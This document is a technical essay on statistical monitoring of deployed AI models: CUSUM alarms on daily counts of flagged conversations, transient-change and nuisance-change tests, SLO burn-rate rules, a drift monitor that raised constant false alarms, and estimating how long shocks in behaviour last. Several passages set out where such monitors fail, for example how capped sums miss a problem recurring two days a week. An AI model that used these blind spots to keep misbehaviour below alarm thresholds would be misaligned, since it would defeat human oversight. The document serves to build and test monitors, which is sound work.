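An alarm is good evidence that the monitored rate has left its baseline. The CUSUM can also be used to estimate when this happened, because the most likely start date is the day after the sum was last at zero. In the table that is day 5, which is correct. Xie suggests several responses to an alarm, including human review, an audit, switching to a fallback system and suspending the affected feature. These differ greatly in expense and disruption, and the best choice depends partly on whether the rise will last.

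The alarm alone is little help in telling whether the drift is transient or persistent. Six days at around 16 flags brought the CUSUM to 10.5, but a single day with 36 flags would have brought it to 10.9. The CUSUM also falls slowly. If the rate returned to normal straight after the alarm on day 10, the CUSUM would lose only 1.3 a day on average and would stay above 6.9 for about two more days. The standard theory doesn't help either, because it assumes that a changed rate stays changed.

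## Can a test tell a brief change from a lasting one while it is under way?

Suppose the judge flags 30 conversations on Monday and 10 on Tuesday. Monday adds $0.47 \times 30 - 6 = 8.1$ to the CUSUM, enough to pass the alarm threshold of 6.9 even if it started at zero. Chance would almost never produce 30 flags when the expected count is 10, so the alarm correctly detects a change on Monday. But the count is back to its expected level on Tuesday, so a rollback then would have nothing to fix.

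### Limiting what one day can add

An operator who wants to ignore such days can cap each day's score, for instance at 2:

$$W_n = \max(0,\; W_{n-1} + \min(2,\; 0.47X_n - 6))$$

Any day with 18 flags or more now adds 2 to the sum. Three such days bring it to 6, so it takes at least four to pass 6.9. The days don't have to be consecutive, but quiet days in between lower the sum. In the example, Monday raises the sum to 2 and Tuesday lowers it to 0.7.

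The cap also delays the detection of real shifts. After a lasting rise to 16 flags a day, about a third of days have 18 or more, and the cap reduces their scores. This lowers the average daily gain from 1.52 to 0.98 and lengthens the average delay from 5 days to about 7.5. Because capping also makes false alarms rarer, the operator can lower the threshold to shorten the delay. With a threshold of 6.1, the delay is about 7 days, an alarm still takes four high days, and false alarms are still more than 2,500 days apart on average.

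The cap does the most harm when the rise is severe. A lasting jump to 30 flags a day would trip the plain CUSUM on the first or second day and the capped one on the fourth. On a service with a million conversations a day, that jump means 10,000 extra bad conversations daily, so the two- or three-day delay would let through 20,000 to 30,000 more of them. For dangerous behaviours, it makes sense to run an uncapped alarm as well.

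Capping removes short pulses but not slower transient changes. If a shock starts at 30 flags and its excess shrinks by 30% a day, the expected counts over the first four days are 30, 24, 19.8 and 16.9. The capped sum passes 6.9 on the fourth day, when more than half of the rise has already gone. Capping can also hide a recurring problem. Two 30-flag days in every seven, with normal days between them, average 15.7 flags a day, nearly as many as a lasting rise to 16 would produce. But the capped sum never reaches 6.9, because it climbs only to 4 each week and then falls back to zero.

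### Catching a change before it ends

Statisticians have studied temporary changes for decades, partly for radar and sonar. Noonan (2021), in *Online change-point detection for a transient change*, sets out the usual model, in which observations follow one distribution, switch to another for a limited number of observations, and then switch back.

Average detection delay is a poor measure of success for brief changes, because an alarm may come after the change is over. *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021) instead uses the probability of detecting the change within a given interval. Researchers limit false alarms by setting either a minimum average time between them or a maximum probability of one occurring in any period of a given length.

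If the operator knows that the change will last *L* days, the natural statistic is the sum of the last *L* daily scores, which in the running example is the number of flags. A normal week has about 70 flags. An alarm set to go off at 96 or more in a week would give a false alarm about once in 1,000 days. If the rate rises to 16 flags a day for exactly one week, the alarm has about a 95% chance of going off within that week. The chance is about 70% for a five-day rise and little more than 20% for a three-day rise.

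Operators rarely know in advance how long a change will last. Wu and Siegmund (2022), in *Sequential Detection of Transient Signals in High Dimensional Data Stream*, compared several methods on simulated changes lasting 20 to 50 observations. A moving average did best when its window matched the length of the change, but its performance depended heavily on the window length. An exponentially weighted average, which gives each observation 5% less weight than the one after it, did about as well overall as a test that searched over many possible lengths. Wu and Siegmund recommend the exponentially weighted average because it is simple and doesn't require knowing the length of the change. They also describe a 2012 proposal by Guépié and colleagues, a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test that uses only a limited window of past observations.

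Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, work out the best possible test when only an alarm within the first $\xi$ observations after a change counts as a success. If $\xi = 1$, the best test is the Shewhart chart, which judges each observation separately. For longer windows, the test adds up the likelihood ratios for every start date in the window:

$$W_t = \ell_t + \ell_t\ell_{t-1} + \dots + \ell_t\ell_{t-1}\cdots\ell_{t-\xi+1}$$

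Here $\ell_t$ is the probability of day *t*'s count if the change is in effect, divided by its probability if it is not. In the earlier betting picture, a new gambler arrives every day with \$1 and leaves after $\xi$ days, and $W_t$ is the total held by the remaining gamblers. Raising an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a fixed threshold of *A* dollars guarantees an average of at least *A* days between false alarms. The exactly optimal version adjusts the threshold to the most recent evidence, but the calculation is practical only for windows of two or perhaps three observations.

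Their results also show that a change must last longer than about $\ln A / D$ days for a test to catch it reliably, where *D* is again the average daily score after the change. For a rise from 10 to 16 flags and 1,000 days between false alarms, that is $6.9/1.52$, or about 4.5 days. If the window is longer than this by a fixed proportion, the fixed-threshold test becomes almost certain to succeed as the operator makes false alarms rarer and lengthens the window to match. Much shorter changes usually go undetected. A Shewhart chart with its limit at 22 flags has only a 9% chance of catching a rise to 16 on its first day.

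None of these tests is designed to tell a temporary change from a permanent one. Tajer and Heydari point out that their success measure excludes everything after the window, so the same theory applies to both kinds of change. A permanent rise to 16 flags would trigger the seven-day count just as a one-week rise would.

### When a change comes in stages

Some changes pass through temporary phases before they settle. Zou, Fellouris and Veeravalli (2017), in *Quickest Change Detection under Transient Dynamics*, give the example of a power-line failure, which sends the grid through several phases before it reaches a new steady state. They assume the operator knows the order of the phases and what the data look like in each, but not when the change begins or how long each phase lasts.

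The earlier example of a gradual release fits these assumptions, with 13 expected flags a day while half the users have the new version and 16 once everyone does. A count of *X* then has two scores against the normal rate, $z_1 = 0.26X - 3$ for the partial release and $z_2 = 0.47X - 6$ for the full one. The test of Zou and colleagues keeps two running sums:

$$A_n = \max(0, A_{n-1}) + z_1$$
$$B_n = \max(0, A_{n-1}, B_{n-1}) + z_2$$

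The test raises an alarm when either sum passes the threshold. Because *B* can start from the value *A* has reached, the evidence from the partial release still counts after the full release begins.

On average, the evidence grows by 0.41 a day during the partial release and by 1.52 afterwards. If the partial release lasts *d* days, the delay is approximately

$$d + \frac{6.9 - 0.41d}{1.52}$$

For a one-week partial release, this gives 9.7 days, compared with about 11.5 days for a test that discards the first week's counts. If the partial release lasts longer than about 17 days, the alarm will usually come before the release is complete.

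The method has a weakness when the phases differ from normal data in opposite directions. Zou and colleagues give an example in which every possible observation fits one of the phases better than it fits normal data, so the statistic never returns to zero even when nothing has changed. Their weighted version applies a small penalty for moving to the next phase. With a threshold of *b*, it guarantees an average of at least $e^b/2$ observations between false alarms, whatever the phases look like. They also prove that its detection delay is close to the shortest possible when false alarms are rare and the phases are long.

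The model is built on the assumption that the last phase never ends. A viral craze would set off the same alarm as the bad release if it produced 13 flags a day for a week, then 16 a day for a few days, then 10 again.

### Ignoring changes that don't matter

An operator may also want to ignore one kind of change and react to another. *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change* (Lau and Tay, 2019) gives the example of a motor bearing with a vibration sensor. The vibration changes when the motor goes from idle to active, which is harmless, and when the bearing fails.

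They assume four known distributions: *f* for normal data, $f_n$ after the harmless (nuisance) change, *g* after the critical change and $g_n$ after both. Neither change reverses, and the operator knows neither date. For each possible starting point *k*, the test compares an explanation that includes a critical change with the best one that doesn't. If $L_p(r,s)$ is the probability of observations *r* to *s* under distribution *p*, the comparison is

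$$\Lambda(k,t) = \frac{\text{the larger of } L_g(k,t) \text{ and } L_{g_n}(k,t)}{\text{the largest value of } L_f(k,j-1) \times L_{f_n}(j,t) \text{ over all } j}$$

The denominator allows the nuisance change to have happened on any date *j*, or not at all. The test raises an alarm when the logarithm of $\Lambda$ reaches *b* for some recent *k*. The average time between false alarms is at least $e^b/2$ observations, no matter when the nuisance change occurs. In simulations with rare false alarms, the test detected the critical change sooner than a two-stage method that ran a separate CUSUM for each possible change. If the first stage of that method declared a nuisance change, the second looked only for a critical change on top of it, so a mistake in the first stage carried over into the second.

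Lau and Tay prove that the delay is close to the best possible only if *g* is not too similar to $f_n$. This matters in the flu-season example, where health questions rise from 10% to 28% of the traffic. If the operator records only the total number of flags, a flu season and a worse model both produce 16 a day, so *g* and $f_n$ are identical and the test can never raise a justified alarm. Recording topics as well makes the two easy to distinguish, because only the flu season changes the number of health questions.

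If a brief rise and a lasting one both raise the count to 16, their data have the same distribution while both are going on. A test therefore can't tell them apart during that time, even if it treats the brief rise as the nuisance and the lasting one as the critical change. If the operator wants to ignore rises of up to three days, the first three days of any rise fit a harmless explanation as well as a serious one, so evidence for a lasting change can start to build only on the fourth day. The capped CUSUM imposes the same minimum wait.

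### Burn rates and confirmation rules

Engineers who run large websites have a similar problem telling brief rises in failed requests from lasting ones. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* describes the rules its engineers recommend. A service has a target, such as 99.9% successful requests over 30 days. The permitted 0.1% of failures is its error budget, and the burn rate is the current failure rate divided by the permitted one. At a burn rate of 1 the budget lasts 30 days, and at 10 it lasts three.

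| Burn rate | Long window | Short window | Budget used | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 2% | Page an engineer |
| 6 | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 5% | Page an engineer |
| 3 | 24 hours | 2 hours | 10% | Open a ticket |
| 1 | 3 days | 6 hours | 10% | Open a ticket |

An alert goes off only if the burn rate exceeds the limit in both windows. The long window shows that the failures have done enough damage to matter, and the short one shows that they are still happening. In Google's example, 15% of a service's requests fail for 10 minutes. The alert starts about 5 minutes after the failures begin and stops 5 minutes after they end. With the one-hour window alone, it would have continued for an hour after they ended.

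These rules match the urgency of the response to the speed of the damage, and they withdraw the alert quickly when the damage stops. They don't predict whether a problem will last, so a severe ten-minute failure pages an engineer even if it is about to end. The slow alerts come closest to testing for persistence, and Google Cloud recommends longer windows for them so that short-term variations even out.

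Google advises against the more obvious rule of alerting only after the failure rate has stayed above a limit for a set time. If that time is one hour, a total outage goes unreported for an hour and uses 140% of the month's error budget. The timer also restarts whenever the rate dips below the limit. With a ten-minute requirement, a system that failed completely for five minutes out of every ten would never trigger an alert, though each failure would use almost 12% of the budget.

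A rule that requires *k* bad days out of the last *m* tolerates dips better. In the running example, an operator could raise an alarm when 4 of the last 7 days have 15 or more flags. This rule would raise a false alarm about once every 1,500 days and take nearly a week to detect a lasting rise to 16. If the four days had to be consecutive, the average delay would be more than nine days, even with the daily limit lowered to 14.

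| Rule | Days between false alarms | One day with 30 flags | Lasting rise to 16 | Lasting rise to 30 | Two 30-flag days every week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CUSUM, threshold 6.9 | Probably over 5,000 | Alarm | 5 days | 1 or 2 days | Alarm |
| Capped CUSUM, threshold 6.1 | Over 2,500 | Almost never an alarm | 7 days | 4 days | Rarely an alarm |
| 15 or more flags on 4 of 7 days | About 1,500 | Almost never an alarm | Nearly 7 days | 4 days | Rarely an alarm |
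| Seven-day total of 96 or more | About 1,000 | Sometimes an alarm | 5 days | 2 days | Alarm |

The *k*-out-of-*m* rule does about as well as the capped CUSUM here and is much easier to explain to colleagues. Neither accounts for how bad a bad day is, so both miss the recurring problem. The seven-day total catches it, but some single bad days also trigger it.

Google's published numbers don't suit rare behaviours. If the operator permits an average rate of 0.6%, a burn rate of 14.4 means that 8.6% of conversations are flagged. A sample of 2,000 conversations a day contains only about seven in five minutes, so a single flag exceeds that limit. A rise to 0.8% is a burn rate of 1.3, which only the slowest alert can detect. Chance alone would push the three-day rate above that alert's limit on about one normal day in eight.

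Google describes the same difficulty for services with little traffic. At 10 requests an hour, one failure makes that hour's failure rate 10%, which is a burn rate of 100. Its suggestions include generating artificial requests, which resembles running a probe set, and monitoring related services together. It warns that successful artificial requests can hide failures that affect real users.

Two windows still work with daily counts. An operator could set an alarm to go off only when the seven-day total is at least 96 and the two-day total is at least 26. One day with 40 flags would set it off. The seven-day total would then stay at about 100 for a week, but the alarm would clear on the third day, when the two-day total fell back to about 20.

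### A monitor that kept raising the alarm

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a monitor that was supposed to tell isolated spikes from sustained drift and respond to each automatically. Three existing models forecast quantities such as weather, electricity use and road traffic, and a small adapter corrected the forecasts as the true values came in. The monitor, which Han and Qu call a gate, controlled how strongly the adapter reacted to each new error.

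When the gate detected an isolated spike, it limited the spike's influence or skipped the update, but sustained drift led it to make the adapter learn faster for the next 50 steps. It used an e-process that compared each new error score with the previous 250 and declared drift when the evidence reached 20 to 1. This limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5% if the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same scores is equally likely.

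Han and Qu set the experiment's design before running it. They combined five datasets, three forecasting models, three random seeds and three versions of the gate, for 135 runs. Each run raised between 18 and 1,340 alarms. If the 5% limit had held, about 7 runs should have raised any.

They then checked whether their own code was at fault by giving it artificial data.

| Data | Runs with at least one alarm |
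|---|---|
| Real forecasting streams | 135 of 135 |
| Independent artificial scores, starting with a full comparison window | 0 of 60 |
| Independent artificial scores, starting with an empty window as in the real runs | 1 of 60 |
| Artificial data without drift, processed by the complete adapting system | 60 of 60 |

The last row is the clearest evidence of false alarms because the artificial data had no drift, whereas the real streams may have contained real changes that justified some of the alarms. The adapter was learning throughout, and its adjustments made the error scores dependent on one another. All 60 runs raised their first alarm within 67 steps. Han and Qu could not say which part of the system was responsible.

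The false alarms did damage because each one triggered the response to drift. One weather stream contains a brief period of large errors, ending with an extreme error at step 18,536. During that period the gate declared drift every 5 to 10 steps, so the adapter never returned to its normal learning speed. With one forecasting model, the error at step 18,536 was 12 times as large as without the gate. With the other two, the adapter's errors grew so large that Han and Qu stopped the runs.

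The gate had a branch for isolated spikes, but its designers had switched it off for the 50 steps after each drift alarm. Those periods now ran together, so the branch stayed off and the gate handled the extreme error as a normal update. Further tests traced the runaway errors to a partial reset of the adapter's estimate of its own uncertainty, which was part of the drift response. The errors occurred only when the adapter received the true values immediately. With a delay of 96 steps, none of the nine runs failed, although the gate still made the forecasts worse.

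The gate did no better on the drift it was built for. On artificial data with real shifts, the adapter took longer to recover with the gate than without it for all three seeds (155 steps instead of 127 with one seed), and its final error was roughly four times as large. Replacing the e-process with e-detectors didn't help, because they also raised alarms in all 135 runs.

The limit on spikes, which resembles capping a day's score, was the useful part. When Han and Qu corrupted 5% of the true values on one dataset, the adapter's error rose by 332% without the gate and by 15% with the spike limit alone. The spike limit offers no guarantee about false alarms. It also failed against lasting corruption, and a level shift in the true values made every version much worse on several datasets.

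Forecast errors are a harsher test than daily counts of bad conversations. In Han and Qu's set-up, each true value was a block of 96 future readings, and consecutive blocks shared 95 of them, so neighbouring scores were bound to be correlated. Conversations with different users are much closer to independent. A chatbot also doesn't usually retrain itself after every answer, and a person normally decides whether to roll it back. A 100% alarm rate in that set-up therefore doesn't imply the same rate for behaviour monitors.

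The same assumptions can still fail more mildly. Flags cluster around news events, and traffic differs between weekdays and weekends. If clustering doubles the variance of the daily count in the running example, the plain CUSUM raises a false alarm roughly every four months instead of once in many years. A deployment resembles Han and Qu's system more closely if software adjusts a prompt or filter after each alarm, because each adjustment changes the data the monitor uses next.

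Han and Qu recommend testing the deployed monitor, as well as the theory behind it, on data that contains no change. A company could replay several months of normal traffic through its complete system, including any automatic responses, and count the alarms.

### The first day

Chen and Liu identified that a one-day pulse and a permanent shift of the same size produce the same data on the day they begin, so no statistical test can tell them apart that day. If an operator believed beforehand that one rise in five is permanent, and the count reaches 16 today, the operator's estimate of the chance that this rise is permanent should still be one in five this evening.

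Each later day changes the odds by the likelihood ratio for its count:

$$\frac{P(\text{shift})}{P(\text{pulse})} = \text{prior odds} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} 1.6^{X_i} e^{-6}$$

The product starts with tomorrow, $i = 1$, because today's ratio is 1. If the probability of a permanent shift starts at 20%, another count of 16 tomorrow raises it to 53%. The same count the next day raises it to 84%, and a third day at 16 raises it to 96%. If tomorrow's count is 10 instead, the probability drops from 20% to 6%.

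A shock that fades gradually is harder to rule out than a one-day pulse. If the excess shrinks by 30% a day, tomorrow's expected count is 14.2, compared with 16 for a permanent shift. On average, the counts do not favour a permanent shift by more than 20 to 1 until the sixth day after the rise begins.

Evidence about the cause of a rise, which the total count doesn't provide, can help show on the first day whether the rise will last. If the company released a new version that morning, and only that version's users have the higher rate, the rise will probably last until someone fixes the version. If a probe set shows no change and all the extra flags come from questions about one news story, the rise will probably fade.

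Hourly data can also help. If all the extra flags came between 2 and 3 p.m. and the evening was normal, the operator knows the rise has stopped, at least for now. The limit still applies, but to the first hour instead of the first day.

Grading more of today's conversations gives a more precise estimate of today's rate but no evidence about tomorrow's. The larger sample helps when tomorrow's conversations are graded too. With 20,000 graded conversations a day instead of 2,000, the expected count tomorrow is 100 after a pulse and 160 after a permanent shift, so that one day's count will nearly always distinguish the two.

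## How long do shocks last, and how well can that be estimated?

An operator has some reason to wait out a rise in bad behaviour if past rises have usually halved within two days, but if they took a month to halve, waiting would let through many more bad conversations. Operators can try to estimate how fast shocks fade from the daily counts they already have, because even an uneventful month contains many small shocks. The standard estimate makes shocks look shorter than they are, sometimes by a factor of ten or more.

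### From a coefficient to a half-life

The impulse response of a series is the amount that a shock of size 1 today adds to the expected value *k* days from now. The simplest model that produces a fading response is the first-order autoregression, in which each day's deviation from the baseline is a fixed fraction of the previous day's, plus a new shock:

$$x_t = \phi x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the deviation on day *t*, $\phi$ is the coefficient and $\varepsilon_t$ is that day's shock. A shock of 1 adds $\phi$ to the next day's deviation and $\phi^k$ to the deviation *k* days later. The half-life is therefore $\ln 0.5 / \ln \phi$ days. The same formula applied to Chen and Liu's $\delta$, but $\delta$ describes one event with a known date, while $\phi$ describes every shock in the series. An operator estimates $\phi$ by least squares, fitting a line that uses each day's deviation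 to predict the next day's.

| Coefficient | Half-life in days |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 |
| 0.97 | 23 |
| 0.99 | 69 |

When the coefficient is close to 1, a small error in estimating it causes a large error in the half-life. Raising the coefficient from 0.5 to 0.7 adds less than a day to the half-life, while raising it from 0.97 to 0.99 adds more than six weeks. At exactly 1, the series has a unit root and the shock never fades.

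### Too few days

With 60 days of data and a true coefficient of 0.9, the least-squares estimate is typically about 0.84. That implies a half-life of 4 days instead of the true 6.6.

The error arises because the operator has to estimate the baseline from the same 60 days. A slow rise that takes up a third of the record raises the average. The high days then look closer to normal than they were, and the normal days look too low, so the series seems to return to its average faster than it does.

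In 1954 the statistician Maurice Kendall worked out that the average error is roughly $-(1+3\phi)/n$ for a record of *n* days. Amihud and Hurvich (2002), in *Predictive Regressions*, use his result to correct an estimate $\hat\phi$:

$$\hat\phi_c = \hat\phi + \frac{1+3\hat\phi}{n} + \frac{3(1+3\hat\phi)}{n^2}$$

With $\hat\phi = 0.84$ and $n = 60$, the corrected estimate is 0.90. The correction removes most of the average error, but a single estimate can still be much too high or too low.

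Andrews (1993) introduced a method that also gives exact confidence intervals, provided the shocks follow a normal distribution. For each possible true coefficient, a computer can simulate many records of the same length and estimate the coefficient from each. The corrected value is the true coefficient for which the operator's own estimate would be the median result. Lopez, Murray and Papell (2009), in *Median-Unbiased Estimation in DF-GLS Regressions and the PPP Puzzle*, reprint Andrews's figures, including these for 60 observations:

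| True coefficient | Median estimate | Middle 90% of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.753 | 0.567 to 0.870 |
| 0.90 | 0.846 | 0.676 to 0.938 |
| 0.97 | 0.906 | 0.750 to 0.982 |
| 1.00 | 0.928 | 0.777 to 0.999 |

An operator whose estimate is 0.846 would correct it to 0.9. But true coefficients from about 0.77 to 1 could easily have produced that estimate, so the 90% interval for the half-life runs from about 2.6 days to infinity. Two months of data can't rule out shocks that never fade, even though the uncorrected estimate suggests a half-life of four days. With 200 days of data and the same corrected value of 0.9, the interval narrows to about 4 to 17 days.

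Economists have had the same trouble with exchange rates. By the mid-1990s they largely agreed that when two countries' price levels, converted into the same currency, move out of line, half the gap closes in three to five years. Those figures came mostly from least-squares estimates. Later studies applied better methods to quarterly data since 1973, and their intervals for this half-life mostly ran from about one year to infinity. Lopez and colleagues then used more than a century of annual data for nine countries and a less biased way of removing the average. The median half-life was 7.5 years, with a typical 95% interval from 2.9 to 21 years.

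In daily terms, that is like estimating a half-life of about a week from four months of counts and finding that it could be anywhere from three days to three weeks. The intervals may also be biased towards short half-lives, because Lopez and colleagues left out seven countries for which a test could not rule out a unit root.

### Noise in the daily count

An autoregression fitted to daily counts treats them as exact measurements of the behaviour rate, but each count also contains sampling noise. If Tuesday's sample happens to include more bad conversations than usual, that has no effect on Wednesday's. The noise therefore weakens the correlation between one day and the next, even if the underlying rate changes slowly. As Schuurman, Houtveen and Hamaker (2015) explain in *Incorporating measurement error in n = 1 psychological autoregressive modeling*, the coefficient shrinks in proportion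 to the share of the variance that is noise, $\lambda$:

$$\text{measured coefficient} = (1-\lambda)\,\phi$$

If half the variance is noise, a true coefficient of 0.9 looks like 0.45, and a half-life of 6.6 days looks like 21 hours.

For rare behaviours the noise share can be much higher than half. Suppose the expected count in the running example wanders around 10 with a standard deviation of 1 flag. Its variance is 1, while the sampling noise has a variance of about 10, so noise makes up 91% of the total. Grading more conversations lowers that share:

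| Conversations graded per day | Noise share | Measured coefficient | Apparent half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 91% | 0.08 | 7 hours |
| 20,000 | 50% | 0.45 | 21 hours |
| 200,000 | 9% | 0.82 | 3.5 days |
| All, with no noise | 0% | 0.90 | 6.6 days |

A longer record doesn't help here, because even after ten years of grading 2,000 conversations a day, the operator would have a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

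One remedy is to fit a model with a separate noise term. Noise lowers the correlation between days by the same factor at every distance, so it doesn't change how quickly the correlation falls as the days get further apart. With $\phi = 0.9$ and noise making up half the variance, the correlation is 0.45 between neighbouring days and 0.405 between days two apart. Dividing the second by the first gives back 0.9. A noise-free series with a coefficient of 0.45 would have a two-day correlation of only about 0.2.

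In practice this takes a lot of data. Schuurman and colleagues simulated 1,000 series for each of several conditions and fitted the model by maximum likelihood, the standard method. With 100 observations, between 10% and 55% of the fits set one of the two variances to zero, usually the noise variance. With 500 observations, almost 13% still did. A researcher who saw this might conclude that there was no noise and go back to the biased model. Bayesian fits, which average over the plausible values instead of picking the best one, did better in short series. Schuurman and colleagues also applied the models to the daily moods of eight women and found that about 30% to 50% of the variance was noise, depending on the person.

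Psychologists don't know how noisy a mood questionnaire is, but operators can calculate the sampling noise in a count of independent conversations from the sample size and the rate. In the running example, its variance is about 10. An operator can fix the noise term at that value instead of estimating it. If the counts have a total variance of 20 and a day-to-day correlation of 0.45, half the variance is noise and the corrected coefficient is $0.45/0.5 = 0.9$.

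This shortcut fails when the real movement is small. At 2,000 conversations a day, the total variance in the table's example is 11, of which 10 is sampling noise. With 60 days of counts, the operator can estimate the variance only to within about 2 either way, which is too imprecise to tell 11 from 10 or usefully estimate the real movement. The noise figure is also a minimum, because flags that cluster on certain days, or a judge that is stricter on some days than others, add noise that can't be calculated from the sample size.

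### How much of a surprise will last

The autoregression gives every shock the same half-life. Another model, which economists have used since 1960, assumes that each day brings one change that lasts for ever and another that is gone the next day. It is known as the local-level model:

$$y_t = m_t + w_t, \qquad m_t = m_{t-1} + u_t$$

The count $y_t$ is the current level $m_t$ plus temporary noise $w_t$. The level changes each day by $u_t$, and these changes last. The operator sees only $y_t$.

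The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements, estimates the level. Each day it compares the new count with the previous estimate and moves the estimate by a fixed share *K* of the difference. If *q* is the variance of the lasting changes divided by the variance of the noise, the share settles at

$$K = \frac{\sqrt{q^2+4q}-q}{2}$$

Suppose the noise variance is 10 and the level moves with a variance of 1 a day, so $q = 0.1$. Then $K = 0.27$, and the filter treats 27% of any surprise as lasting. If the estimated level is 10 and today's count is 16, the new estimate is 11.6, which is also the forecast for tomorrow and for every later day. If the count stays at 16, the estimate goes to 12.8, 13.7 and 14.3 over the next three days. If the count instead drops back to 10 and stays there, the estimate falls to 11.2 and then 10.9.

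The calculation is the same as an exponentially weighted average that gives the newest count a weight of 27%. Many dashboards already plot such an average, usually with a weight chosen to make the line look smooth. Under the model, the right weight depends on how much lasting changes vary relative to noise. It is about 10% if the variance of lasting changes is a hundredth of the noise variance, and 62% if the two variances are equal.

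The 27% is the average share of a surprise that lasts, not the probability that a rise is permanent. It is the same whether the count jumps to 16 or to 60. In a real system, small surprises are mostly sampling noise, while a jump to 60 means that something has happened, yet the filter would put the level at only 23.5 that evening.

Estimating *q* poses the same difficulty that Schuurman and colleagues faced. When lasting changes are small, maximum likelihood often sets their variance to exactly zero, and the filter then does not respond to any new evidence of a lasting rise. The model is also unrealistic over long periods. If the level moves at random by about 1 flag a day, it will typically have moved by 19 after a year, nearly twice the baseline.

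### Comparing days that are far apart

Both models draw conclusions about the distant future mainly from how neighbouring days are related. Cochrane (1988), in *How Big Is the Random Walk in GNP?*, measured persistence from long differences instead. His variance ratio, here in its usual form, compares changes over *k* periods with changes over one:

$$V(k) = \frac{\text{variance of } (y_{t+k}-y_t)}{k \times \text{variance of } (y_{t+1}-y_t)}$$

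If every change is permanent and independent of the others, the variance of the total change grows in proportion to time, so the ratio is 1. If all shocks fade, the variance stops growing and the ratio falls towards zero. A value in between roughly measures how much of the short-term movement lasts.

Earlier researchers had fitted short autoregressive models to US economic output and concluded that shocks to it were largely permanent. Cochrane found little long-term persistence in the same kind of data. In a later note on *How Big is the Random Walk in GNP?* he explains that researchers fit such models to forecast one step ahead, so the models can do badly over long periods.

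The next table applies the idea to two versions of the running example, both with a noise variance of 10. In the first, lasting shocks change the level, adding a variance of 1 a day. In the second, all shocks fade with a coefficient of 0.9, and the underlying rate has a variance of 10.

| Days apart | Variance of the change, lasting moves | Variance of the change, fading shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 22 |
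| 7 | 27 | 30 |
| 30 | 50 | 39 |
| 90 | 110 | 40 |

Over one day or one week the two systems look almost the same, though the one whose shocks fade seems slightly more changeable. By 90 days the difference is obvious, with a variance ratio of 0.06 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

A year contains only four separate 90-day periods, which is too few to estimate the variance of 90-day changes well. Companies also replace their AI models every few months, so a 90-day change may compare two different models. The variance ratio is most useful for checking a half-life calculated from a fitted coefficient. If the statistical model implies that the variance should level off after a month, but it keeps rising in the data, the estimated half-life is too short.

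### Estimates from AI systems

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, studied persistence within single conversations. They told language models to write exactly three formal bullet points, then asked for increasingly conflicting changes, such as adding a personal anecdote, over eight turns. At each turn they measured how far a model's word probabilities differed from those of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They then predicted the change in this gap *D* from its current size:

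$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t + \text{noise}$$

The slope *b* equals $\phi - 1$. Dongre and colleagues got slopes between −0.96 and −2.44 and concluded that a restoring force pulls the models back towards a stable level. But a slope of −1 means $\phi = 0$, and unrelated random numbers would also produce that slope, because an unusually high number is usually followed by a more ordinary one. Four of the six slopes lie between −0.96 and −1.25. The steepest implies $\phi = -1.44$, which would make the deviations change sign and grow by 44% every turn instead of shrinking. Eight turns are too few to fit such a model reliably, but the experiment shows that the gap did not keep growing over those turns. In separate simulated customer-service conversations, reminding the models of the user's goal reduced the average gap by 6% to 12%.

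*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) argues that drift within a conversation can slow but never reverse until someone clears the context. Its reason is that a correction leaves the earlier, uncorrected text in place, where it can still affect later answers. This makes relapses plausible, but that text's influence can shrink even while it stays in the context. The smaller gap after reminders and the single corrective exchange that restored the models' manner in *ContextEcho* both count against the claim that drift never reverses without clearing the context.

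In *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, Kopteva (2026) applied autoregressions to a whole population of AI systems. She studied Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to each other. About every six hours in April and May 2026, her software collected up to 750 posts from the previous day and kept the title and first 300 characters of each. A small language model turned each text into a list of 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar lists.

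Kopteva tracked how similar the posts in a sample were, how far their average meaning had moved since the previous sample, and how much the most common words had changed. She removed a straight-line trend from each series, then estimated how long the remaining correlation took to fall to 37% of its starting value (the decay time). She made one estimate from neighbouring samples only and another by fitting a curve to the correlations between samples up to four days apart.

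| Series | Decay time from neighbouring samples | Decay time from the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of posts within a sample | 10.8 hours | 17.1 hours |
| Movement of the average meaning | 5.0 hours | 10.7 hours |
| Change in common words | 4.5 hours | 15.6 hours |

Multiplying these decay times by 0.69 gives half-lives of about 3 to 12 hours. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 14 hours for the shortest decay time. Two of the estimates are also shorter than the gap between samples, so estimating them precisely would require more frequent sampling.

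The estimates from neighbouring samples are shorter in all three rows. Sampling noise could cause this by weakening the correlations, but so could a mixture of fast and slow changes. Kopteva later extended the first series to early August and measured each value against its monthly average. The correlation was 0.76 after six hours and still 0.17 after almost four days. Had it faded at a constant rate matching the first figure, it would have been only about 0.02 by then. These two correlations fit either a series with a fast and a slow component or one with a single half-life of about 39 hours, partly hidden by noise.

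Kopteva measured the meaning and wording of a feed that mixes discussion with advertising and automated posts for creating digital tokens, so her results don't show how long harmful behaviour lasts. A feed could become more dangerous without changing much on these measures, or change its subject completely without doing any harm. Kopteva points out that neighbouring samples may resemble each other because the agents influence one another or because they are all reacting to the same outside event. She also removed trends and monthly averages before estimating how fast the remaining changes faded. That is reasonable for studying short-term memory, but it took out much of any lasting change, so the short decay times are no evidence against lasting drift.

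### One speed for every shock

All the half-lives above rest on the assumption that every shock to a series fades at the same rate. This may be roughly true of the small ups and downs in an ordinary month, which come from shifts in what users ask about, but it is much less likely for the rises that an operator most needs to judge.

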